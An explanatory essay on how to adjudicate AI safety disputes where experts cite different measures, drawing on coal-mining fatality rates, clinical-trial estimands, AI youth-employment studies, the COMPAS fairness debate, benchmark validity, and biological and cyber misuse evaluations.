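# How to adjudicate AI safety disputes where experts measure different things

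## How two sides can cite true figures and still disagree

In disputes over the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), both sides often have figures to cite. One researcher reports how often a model helps with a dangerous task in a test, and another reports how rarely anyone has used it for that purpose. Both can be right because they are measuring different things. Adjudicating such a dispute means working out which parts evidence can settle and who should decide the rest. Specialists in risk assessment, who estimate how likely a hazard is to hurt people and how badly, met the same problem decades ago in workplace safety. One of their examples comes from American coal mines.

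### Coal mining, 1950 to 1970

In *Risk/Benefit Analysis* (1982), Crouch and Wilson plotted accidental deaths in US coal mining in two ways. Between 1950 and 1970, deaths per million tons of coal fell from 1.15 to 0.42, but deaths per thousand miners rose from 1.33 to 1.81 (figures from Laird, *Risk Assessment and Occupational Health*).

Both series are consistent with official counts. *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, from the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), lists 643 deaths among 483,239 miners in 1950 and 260 among 144,480 in 1970, or 1.33 and 1.80 deaths per thousand miners. *Injury Experience In Coal Mining, 1970* (Moyer, 1973) puts that year's output at 609.8 million tons. The 1970 rate is therefore 0.43 deaths per million tons, which differs from Laird's figure by 0.01.

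The two trends are compatible because deaths per ton equal deaths per miner multiplied by miners per ton. In 1950, it took roughly 860 miners to produce a million tons of coal in a year. By 1970, after mechanization, it took 237. The risk to each miner rose by about a third over that period, but the number of miners per ton fell by nearly three quarters, so deaths per ton fell.

The trend also depends on whether deaths are measured per hour worked or per miner. *Injury Experience in Coal Mining, 1969*, a US Bureau of Mines report, lists record lows that year for deaths per ton and per hour, but deaths per miner were higher than in 1950.

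| Year | Deaths | Miners | Per million tons | Per thousand miners | Per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 643 | 483,239 | 1.15 | 1.33 | above 0.85 |
| 1969 | 203 | 133,302 | 0.36 | 1.52 | 0.85 |
| 1970 | 260 | 144,480 | 0.42 | 1.80 | 1.00 |

The entry for hours in 1950 is an inference. If 0.85 was the lowest rate ever, the 1950 rate must have been higher, so the average miner worked fewer than about 1,570 hours that year. In 1969 the average was close to 1,800. Between those two years, the risk of death per hour worked fell, but the risk per year rose because miners worked more hours.

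The risk of coal mining can be measured in deaths per ton or deaths per worker. Crouch and Wilson thought deaths per ton the better measure "from a national point of view", since the country needs a certain amount of coal, but allowed that a labor leader might care more about deaths per worker. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997) retell the example in *Science, Values, and Risk* to show that choosing a measure takes judgment, even for something as definite as death. Laird objects to calling one measure national and the other a labor leader's, because this makes the total look like the public interest and the distribution look like special pleading. That is a strong moral claim to slip in with a choice of units. Kunreuther and Slovic and Laird also describe the same rise of about 36 percent in deaths per employee differently. Kunreuther and Slovic call mining "marginally riskier" by 1970, while Laird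 calls the increase substantial.

### Four choices behind a figure

The coal figures depend on four choices, and a different choice on any one of them can turn the conclusion around.

The *estimand* is the exact quantity a figure is about, as distinct from the method of estimating it. *Injury Experience In Coal Mining, 1968* (Moyer, 1972) recorded that deaths per hour in mining rose 45 percent between 1967 and 1968, while the rate of nonfatal injuries fell slightly. Whether mining became more dangerous therefore depends on which of the two is the estimand.

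The *denominator* is the quantity a count is divided by. Here it is tons, miners or hours, and in disputes about AI it is users, queries or miles. Dividing by miners instead of tons turns a fall of more than 60 percent into a rise of about 35 percent.

The *baseline* is the situation a figure is compared with. The death rate per miner in 1970 was higher than in 1950 but lower than in 1948, when 999 of 507,333 miners died (1.97 per thousand).

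The *time horizon* is the period over which one counts outcomes or follows a trend. Extending it by one year can reverse the trend. The rate per miner was higher in 1970 than in 1950, but by 1971 it had fallen below its 1950 level, to 1.27 per thousand.

Looking over a longer period changes the picture far more than that. In 2025, eight of 62,246 coal miners died, about a tenth of the 1950 rate. The denominator changed in 1973, when MSHA began including office workers in its figures, which would tend to make the later rates look a little better. But this cannot account for the fall, because the rate was already down to 0.96 in 1972.

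### Five kinds of premise

Differences in units and dates explain only part of why people disagree. A conclusion about what to do rests on several kinds of premises, and two people can disagree about any of them. The invented case below is an example.

Suppose a company has built an AI model that finds security flaws in software, and must decide whether to offer it to the public. It has run a six-month trial with a group of software firms. In the six months before the trial, the firms knew of 1,000 flaws in their products, and attackers exploited 40 of them. During the trial, the firms knew of 3,000, and attackers exploited 60. Two advisers cite correct figures from these results but disagree about release. Rao favors it and points out that the share of known flaws that attackers exploited fell by half, from 4 percent to 2 percent. Lind opposes it and points out that the number of flaws they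 exploited rose by half, from 40 to 60.

They may disagree about *present facts*. Lind suspects that the firms overlooked some break-ins and that the true number is therefore above 60. A search of the firms' server logs would largely settle whether they did.

The two sides may also differ in their *forecasts*. The trial admitted only firms that the company had vetted. Its counts cannot establish how many criminals would use the model in the year after a public release, because that has not happened yet, though some counts might make one guess better than another.

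The two sides can also agree on a figure but disagree about its cause. Rao accepts that the number of exploited flaws rose by 20 but thinks attackers were busier everywhere that season, and that the firms would have suffered just as much without the model. To find out, someone would need to look at similar firms outside the trial. Coal mining deaths raise the same question about cause. NIOSH, the US government's institute for research on workplace safety, reports that death rates in coal mining rose in the decade before the Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969 and fell after it. That sequence fits the view that the law saved lives, but it doesn't by itself rule out that new machinery, or the closing of the worst mines, caused much of the decline.

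Two sides can also disagree because they define a term differently. Rao uses "attack" to mean a break-in in which someone loses money or data, while Lind uses it to mean any unauthorized entry. Neither has the facts wrong, but they could argue for a long time about whether attacks are common before noticing that they are counting different events.

The two sides may also differ in their *values*. Rao and Lind could agree on everything so far, including a forecast that release would give thousands of small firms protection they could not otherwise afford but expose some hospitals with outdated software to more break-ins. Rao might still think the trade is worth making, while Lind thinks it is wrong to protect one group by endangering another that never agreed to it. Server logs can't settle that disagreement because it is about what is right, not what would happen.

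In practice, a single claim often combines several premises. "The model is safe enough to release" includes a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition of "safe" and a view about how much danger is acceptable. Even the opening exchange of percentages was partly about values, because the share of flaws that attackers exploit matters to a firm deciding whether it can keep up with repairs, while the total matters to the people whose records are stolen.

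### What adjudication means

The adjudicator's job here is to have someone check the logs, find comparison firms, count attacks under both definitions, and collect forecasts with honest statements of uncertainty, rather than to pick a winner between Rao and Lind. The remaining tradeoff between small firms and hospitals is for whoever has the authority to decide it, which might be the company's board, a regulator or a legislature. The adjudicator should also say which of them has that authority and why.

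Crouch and Wilson wrote that a good analyst should show the decision-maker both trends in coal-mining deaths and leave the choice to them. Laird answers that this assumes the analyst has thought of every relevant way to present the data, which nothing in the method of risk assessment ensures. The coal case supports the objection. Neither of the two standard trends accounts for hours worked, and no death rate reflects the loss of more than 300,000 mining jobs over those twenty years, which miners might well have considered most important. Showing both figures is good practice, but somebody also needs to ask the people affected what other figures matter to them.

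Adjudication can succeed without producing agreement. *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (Sarewitz, 2004), which mainly argues that research tends to supply each side with sound facts of its own, uses the 2000 US presidential election as a comparison. The outcome depended on a whole number, the count of votes in Florida. The certified margin was 537, but more than 175,000 ballots seemed to show either no vote or too many, and whether to include them depended on what counted as a valid vote. An unofficial recount sponsored by the *Miami Herald* found that either candidate could have won, depending on the criteria. The Supreme Court ended the dispute 36 days after the election by letting the certified count stand. People never agreed on the true tally, but most accepted the winner as president.

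Sarewitz concludes that a panel of experts could not have settled the question as quickly or as legitimately. This is a thought experiment, since nobody convened such a panel. It also helped the court that Americans broadly accepted the election rules in advance and that the office would be contested again at the next election. A dispute over releasing an AI model may have neither advantage. Still, the example shows that establishing a fact is different from reaching a decision that people will live with.

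### Error, dishonesty and selective quotation

Not every dispute over figures is an honest disagreement about what to measure. In *Expert Disagreement* (2017), Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, notes that scholars have traditionally explained disagreement among experts by incompetence, venality or ideology. Sandman thinks each explanation is sometimes right, but that much depends on whether the question is settled. An expert who denies that the Earth is round is mistaken, but disagreement is to be expected where the evidence is thin or mixed.

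Error is the easiest source of disagreement to detect, because a reader can redo the arithmetic. Laird gives coal output in 1950 as 516 million tons and the death rate as 1.15 per million tons, but dividing that year's 643 deaths by 516 gives 1.25. The output figure probably covers only bituminous coal, while the deaths include those in anthracite mines. Adding anthracite output brings the rate back to 1.15, so the rate and the trend are sound but the output figure is incomplete. Once someone points out a simple mistake like this, both sides can usually drop the faulty number without giving up anything they care about.

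Whether a person was dishonest depends on what they knew. Laird separates dishonesty from the problem of framing, and gives suppressing information and ignoring data as examples of dishonesty. Readers cannot infer dishonesty from a surprising number. They need evidence about conduct, such as a document showing that the speaker withheld contrary results. They have reason to look for such evidence when a speaker refuses to release the underlying counts or repeats a figure after a public correction.

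Selective quotation is harder to spot because the figure is true. Someone who wanted to alarm the public about mining could compare 1950 with 1968, a year of two major disasters, and report that deaths per miner had risen 74 percent. Someone who wanted to reassure could stop at 1969 and report 14 percent. Moving the end points shows how much of the rise depends on the years chosen. Averaged over five years at each end, the rate rises 22 percent, from 1.44 per thousand in 1950–54 to 1.76 in 1966–70. That rise does not depend on the accident of 30 December 1970, which Moyer records as killing 38 men; without those deaths, the 1970 rate would still have been 1.54. The figures therefore support the claim that mining became deadlier per miner over those two decades, but not the claim that it became 74 percent deadlier.

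Sandman's impression from four decades of consulting is that experts pick out convenient facts more often than they dispute each other's. He used to ask clients' experts for their opponents' best arguments and for what was true in the arguments opponents used most, which is a useful test. Surprisingly often, the experts thought the question unfair. Someone who honestly prefers one measure should be able to state the rival figure correctly and justify that preference without mentioning the result. The justification should also hold when the result changes. For example, a union leader who cited deaths per miner in 1970 because miners are the ones who die has the same reason to cite that rate in 1980, when it was less than half its 1950 level.

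Sandman describes another warning sign from the 2017 American debate over health insurance. Experts who thought a bill had large benefits tended to think its costs were small, and vice versa, although a large reform can have both large benefits and large costs. If Rao turns out to believe that the firms missed no break-ins, that few criminals will use the model, that the extra attacks had other causes, and that only costly break-ins count, those beliefs deserve a second look because they all favor release. This pattern alone proves little, because somebody who had concluded on good evidence that the harms were small would favor release for that reason and hold much the same beliefs.

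## Writing down exactly what each figure measures

Rao and Lind, the two advisers in the invented software case, could have shortened their argument by writing down what each percentage measured. Drug companies now do this before a trial begins. They follow the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, or E9(R1), from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and the drug industry agree on common technical rules. According to ECRIN's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020), ICH adopted the guideline in November 2019 and it took effect in Europe in 2020.

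### The framework for drug trials

The guideline deals with events that happen to patients after treatment starts, a problem in almost every long trial. In a trial of music for people with dementia, some participants may die before researchers measure their symptoms on day 90. In a diabetes trial, doctors will give a second, "rescue" medicine to patients who are doing badly.

Suppose a diabetes trial gives a new drug to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100. After six months, 70 patients on the drug and 65 on the placebo have their blood sugar under control, but 10 of those 70 and 35 of those 65 needed rescue medicine to control it. Researchers could correctly report two different advantages for the drug. The advantage is 5 percentage points if they count everyone whose blood sugar is under control, and 30 points if they count needing rescue medicine as a failure, because that leaves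 60 successes on the drug and 30 on the placebo.

The usual rule in such trials was "intention to treat", which means analyzing every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to. The rule keeps the groups comparable, and researchers often took it to imply the 5-point answer. The 30-point answer is more useful to a patient who wants to avoid a second medicine. Before the guideline, statisticians often made this choice indirectly, through how they handled missing data, so two analyses could appear to address the same question when they actually answered different ones.

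E9(R1) requires researchers to settle the question first by specifying five attributes of the estimand. The *treatment* is the drug as patients take it, and whatever the trial compares it with. The *population* is the patients the claim is about. The *variable* is what researchers record for each patient, such as blood sugar at six months. *Intercurrent events* are events after treatment starts, such as taking rescue medicine or dying, that change what the outcome means or prevent anyone from observing it. Researchers must state how they will handle these events. The *summary measure* turns the individual results into one comparison, such as a difference between two percentages.

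The guideline describes five strategies for intercurrent events. Under a treatment-policy strategy, researchers use the outcome whether or not the event happened, which gives the 5 points above. Under a composite strategy, they make the event part of the outcome, which gives the 30. Under a hypothetical strategy, they estimate what would have happened without the event, for instance if no rescue medicine had existed. This estimate depends on an assumption because nobody observed that outcome. Researchers can also use only the results from before the event (while on treatment), or study only patients who would not have needed rescue on either treatment (principal stratum). That group is hard to identify because each patient receives only one of the two treatments.

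### A version for claims about AI

In ICH's version, the comparison is part of the treatment and the timing is part of the variable. People leave both out of claims about AI so often that each deserves its own line. The adapted form has seven:

1. *System*: which AI system, or how much contact with AI.
2. *Baseline*: the situation without it, or with less of it.
3. *Population*: the people, firms or tasks the claim covers.
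4. *Outcome*: what somebody counted or measured.
5. *Intervening events*: what happened along the way, and how the analysis treats it.
6. *Time horizon*: when counting starts and stops.
7. *Summary measure*: how the counts become one number, including the denominator.

Rao and Lind would have written the same thing on the first six lines. On the seventh, Rao would have written "exploited flaws divided by known flaws", and Lind would have written "number of exploited flaws". They would still disagree about release, but neither could have mistaken the other's figure for an error.

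### AI and young people's jobs

The form is more useful for real evidence, where several lines differ at once. In 2026, researchers in three countries published figures on whether young people are losing work because of generative AI, the kind that produces text and code.

The American figure is a 19 percent employment gap. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far a language model could do their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10 percent in the other three. If employment in the exposed groups had grown as fast as in the others, there would have been 110 young workers in June 2026 for every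 100 at the start. There were 89, or 19 percent fewer.

Almost half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, and total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9 percent, so the figure does not mean that one young worker in five lost a job. Young workers left exposed jobs less often than before, and the gap came from hiring rather than layoffs.

The measure also changed between versions of the paper. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported a 13 percent decline, using data up to July 2025, and later 16 percent. Both figures came from regressions that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, but the 19 percent figure has no such adjustment. On the current measure, the gap grew by 4 points in under a year, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent. Comparing 13 with 19 would overstate that growth as 6 points.

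In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. They also found that total employment did not differ significantly between firms using AI intensively and other firms. The press led with hiring. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28 percent fall in junior hiring in office occupations. Both figures measure changes in hiring, not in how many young people have jobs.

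Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, among young workers or anyone else. CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that the hiring rate for ages 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with low exposure to AI, and from 3.2 to 3 percent in jobs where AI could more easily replace the worker.

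| | US gap | French hires | French headcount | Canadian youth hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Jobs whose tasks a language model could do | Jobs whose tasks generative AI can most easily do or assist | Firms reporting intensive AI use | Jobs where AI could replace the worker |
| Baseline | Less exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs | Other firms | Earlier rates, and jobs with low exposure |
| Population | Full-time workers aged 22–25 at firms using ADP | Ages 21–29 | All workers at the firms | Ages 15–29 |
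| Outcome | Number employed | New permanent contracts | Number employed | New hires |
| Intervening events | Workers who turn 26 or change occupation leave the group | Excludes departures | Hires and departures offset each other | Includes any effects of tariffs and immigration |
| Time horizon | November 2022 to June 2026 | Since late 2022 | Since late 2022 | Six months before November 2022 and before August 2026 |
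| Summary measure | Shortfall against equal growth | Difference in the fall | Difference between firms | Change in the hiring rate |

### Which of these findings conflict

The 19 percent gap is compatible with no general loss of jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the American sample. Total employment in the sample grew about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 4 percent. The researchers report both findings in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026).

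The two French findings don't conflict either. Contract terminations fell along with hires, and a firm that hires and loses fewer people can stay the same size. The headcount also covers workers of every age, so a shift away from young workers might not change it.

The American and Canadian results are harder to reconcile. In the United States, hiring of young people weakened more in exposed jobs. In Canada, by contrast, the youth hiring rate fell by about a sixth in low-exposure jobs and only about a sixteenth in replaceable ones. Both results can be true, because they cover different countries and age groups and classify jobs differently. But the Canadian result contradicts the general claim that young people's hiring falls most wherever jobs are most exposed to AI.

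Some of the difference may come from the type of data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a larger gap in ADP's records than in national surveys, and Statistics Canada used a survey. A fair test would apply the same age range and occupation ratings to surveys from both countries.

Canadian findings also conflict somewhat. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed workers had more trouble finding jobs in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, but departures stayed about equal. The Bank measured unemployment risk since 2019, while Statistics Canada counted hires from 2022. The baseline matters a great deal because hiring in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5 to 1.9 percent between 2022 and 2026, but had been above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the Statistics Canada study, thinks firms may have overhired during the pandemic and then adjusted.

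The real disagreement is about cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) examined the earlier 16 percent figure and said the diagnosis of AI as the cause was flawed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal, though they think several patterns point toward AI, such as the gap continuing to widen long after interest rates peaked. But exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic.

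Their results also depend on which occupations they compare. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the difference to 9 points and left only weak evidence that it was not zero. Something other than AI may have been hurting graduate jobs. Or AI may mostly affect work that people learn through formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. The form can record which comparison they made, but choosing between these explanations requires other evidence.

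Government economists have been cautious about saying what caused recent employment trends. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, could not tell whether the trends came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, population changes or trade tensions. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) similarly judged in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that too little time has passed, and too few firms have adopted AI, to determine its total effect on employment.

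### The COMPAS dispute

More evidence could narrow the disagreement over jobs, but it could not have reconciled the two sides' figures in a well-known dispute over criminal risk scores.

The COMPAS tool scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organization ProPublica, compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. It treated a medium or high score (5 or more) as a prediction of reoffending. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, 2016). ProPublica's published counts are enough to calculate both sides' figures.

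| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher score, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica emphasized the *false positive rate*, the share of non-reoffenders who had received a higher score. It was almost twice as high for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) as for white defendants (349 of 1,488). Northpointe emphasized the *positive predictive value*, the share of people with a higher score who reoffended. It was similar for both groups, and slightly higher for Black defendants. On the form, the two sides had the same system, outcome and time horizon but different populations. ProPublica's was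 everyone who did not reoffend, and Northpointe's was everyone with a higher score.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed how the two figures constrain each other. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p reoffend. Let FNR be the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool scores as low risk. The number of reoffenders it flags correctly is then

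TP = pN × (1 − FNR).

The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend, or TP/(TP + FP), where FP is the number of people flagged wrongly. Rearranging gives

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

The false positive rate, FPR, is FP divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend. Substituting for FP and TP, the N cancels:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 300 of them and 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend, for a false positive rate of 40 percent. In the second group the base rate is 0.3. The tool flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and 120 of the other 700 people, for a false positive rate of about 17 percent. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the tool misses the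 same share of reoffenders in each, but people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

More data would make each of these rates more precise, but the equation would still hold if the data covered every defendant in the country. When base rates differ, all three measures can be equal across groups only if the tool flags nobody who reoffends, which would make it useless, or never flags anyone wrongly, which is not achievable in practice. A court could raise the cut-off score for one group until the false positive rates matched, but then either the predictive values or the false negative rates would differ. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores with more than two levels in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*.

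Several critics accept the algebra but reject the way the dispute uses it. One objection is that the outcome variable in COMPAS research records arrests and charges, not crimes. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing. Bao, Zhou, Zottola and colleagues (2021) raise this and other problems with the data in *It's COMPASlicated*. Better data on actual offending could shrink the conflict, but only by changing what p measures, and such data are hard to get.

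The dispute also involved an ordinary error. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had wrongly kept some reoffenders in its two-year sample. Correcting this did not end the dispute. It lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45 to 36 percent and changes the predictive values, which Northpointe preferred, but barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, which ProPublica preferred.

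Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that unequal error rates do not by themselves show unfairness. In Hedden's thought experiment, each person carries a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and a predictor assigns each person exactly that chance. No predictor could be fairer, but if people with high-chance coins are concentrated in one of two rooms, the rooms will have different false positive rates. This is a good argument against requiring equal error rates for fairness in every case. It is less decisive for COMPAS, because nobody knows a defendant's exact chance of reoffending.

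*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) questions the decision that the scores inform. The trade-off is painful largely because a higher score can help keep someone in jail. If courts used the scores to offer support, or detained far fewer people, a false positive would do much less harm, even though the equation would still apply.

### What the form cannot settle

Somebody still has to decide which quantity matters. E9(R1) assumes that a trial has an objective, from which researchers work out the estimand. In many disputes over AI, people disagree about the objective. A judge reading a COMPAS score wants to know how likely this defendant is to reoffend, so the predictive value is relevant. A defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate. Completing all seven lines for both figures would make this difference clear but would not resolve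 it.

The form also depends on the outcome being a good measure of what people are arguing about. Specialists in testing use the term *construct validity* for how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. Almost everyone agrees on what counts as a death in a coal mine, but people agree less on what counts as "safety", "reasoning" or "harm". Somebody can specify every question in a safety test and its scoring rule without having measured safety.

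In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean, Kearns, Romanou and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language model benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. They found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose the tasks and scored the answers. Only about 16 percent of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. They recommend that benchmark designers first define the phenomenon, then make sure the test measures it and nothing else.

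The second part of that advice is hard to follow. A model that refused every request would get full marks on a test of whether it refuses dangerous ones. Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with models' general ability. A developer could therefore report progress on safety after only building a more capable model. Some safety problems may really shrink as models improve, so these benchmarks aren't necessarily worthless, but a higher score alone is poor evidence of work on safety.

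In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai, Cooper and colleagues (2025) suggest a remedy from the social sciences. They separate four things: the broad concept with its competing meanings, a precise definition of it, the instrument that measures it, and the resulting measurements. Two people who disagree about whether a model is "safe" can then find out whether they have different definitions or only different tests. The seven-line form covers the instrument and the measurements, so an adjudicator would need to add the definition and the reasons for thinking that the outcome on line four measures it fairly.

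The job studies also need to define what they measure, because "exposure" to AI can mean that AI could replace a worker or that it could help one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to separate these using records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in use that automated tasks. They found no such decline where people mainly used AI to help with their work, and for workers over 40 that kind of use went with slightly faster growth. A single exposure rating combines the two, so employment could change quite differently in two countries whose young workers are equally "exposed".

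## What is being measured in four AI safety disputes

Even a well-defined measure often differs from what a policymaker needs to know. In the invented software case, every firm in the trial had passed the company's vetting, so anyone who uses the trial to predict the effects of a public release is assuming that other firms would repair flaws about as fast. This is a *bridging assumption*, which connects the quantity measured to the quantity a decision depends on. People who accept each other's figures often disagree about a bridging assumption that none of them has stated.

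In disputes over AI, the missing step is often an inference from one of three quantities to another. A system's *capability* is what it can do, its *propensity* is what it tends to do in given conditions, and *incidence* is how often it does it in actual use. For example, most locksmiths could burgle a house, but very few would. The number of burglaries by locksmiths depends on both facts and on how often those few get the chance.

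### Biological misuse

Some researchers worry that AI models could help people with little training make a dangerous virus. Much of their evidence comes from tests such as the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, in which models answer questions about laboratory methods and failed experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on this test between 48.3 and 61 percent, all above the reference score for human experts. Each expert answered only some of the questions, so the models and the experts did not take quite the same test. According to the report, a similar test in virology measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

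The main evidence on the other side is a randomized trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 novices around Boston, mostly undergraduates, and assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

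The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent), a ratio of 0.79. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it. Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) had expected 12 percent to succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

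Other results from the trial point to a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Earlier hands-on studies were small or short, so this trial is the best public evidence so far, but its results are consistent with either no benefit or a large one.

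The question tests are evidence of the danger only if a model that answers experts' questions well can also help a novice do the work. Hong and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it can. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. People in the AI group requested their first materials sooner than the others but were about as likely to request the right ones. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

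The trial also shows the difference between *absolute risk*, the total chance of harm when people have the AI system, and *marginal risk*, the part that the system adds beyond existing tools. In the cell task, the success rate with AI was 68.8 percent, 13.5 percentage points higher than with the internet alone. About four fifths of the successes in the AI group would probably have happened without AI.

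Whether marginal or absolute risk matters depends on the decision. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model needs the marginal risk, because blocking the model would remove only the risk it adds. A health ministry deciding how many vaccines to stockpile needs the absolute risk, since an outbreak does the same damage whichever tool the attacker used. Measuring marginal risk against a moving baseline can also hide a large total increase. If regulators compare each new model only with the one before, they could approve ten in a row that each raise attackers' success rate by a fifth, because each increase looks small, even though together they raise it about sixfold.

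A policymaker making a decision about release would want to know how many more serious attempts would succeed because of the model, including attempts by people who would not otherwise have tried. The trial may overstate what novices can do, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks. It may also understate the danger, because it left out people with real training and used models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

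A better test would repeat the trial with current models, add a group with some biological training, and have participants work through one harmless project from start to finish. By a standard calculation, it would also need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as in this trial, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent.

### Hacking

In April 2026, Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, saying that it marked a leap in hacking ability. The organizations were to use it to secure their own software through a program called Project Glasswing. Skeptics accused the company of exaggerating. The dispute has involved at least three different counts: flaws found, flaws exploited by attackers, and flaws fixed.

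The evidence of a jump is clearest for exploiting a known flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. It puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead.

Some skeptics had said that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Anthropic had built two versions of Mythos Preview, and the skeptics' figures were accurate for the early one, which tested close to GPT-5.5. The version that partners received in April was much stronger. The first line of the seven-line form would catch this confusion between versions.

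It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws. Recorded serious flaws at 21 large organizations were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already searched that code, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview's advantage may lie more in raising fewer false alarms.

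People who think the danger is smaller often cite how few flaws attackers exploit. In *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, the security firm VulnCheck identified 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. That was 1.4 percent of the flaws recorded in those months, down from 1.9 percent a year earlier. VulnCheck attributes the drop to growth in the number of flaws recorded. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about the same as in 2024 and 2025, so the lower share does not show that they were less active.

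Rao and Lind disagreed over the same choice of denominator. A steady percentage can also mislead. If the number of flaws recorded in a year reached 100,000 and the exploited share stayed at 1.4 percent, attackers would have exploited 1,400 flaws, nearly three times as many as in the first half of 2026. An adjudicator should therefore ask for the count as well as the share.

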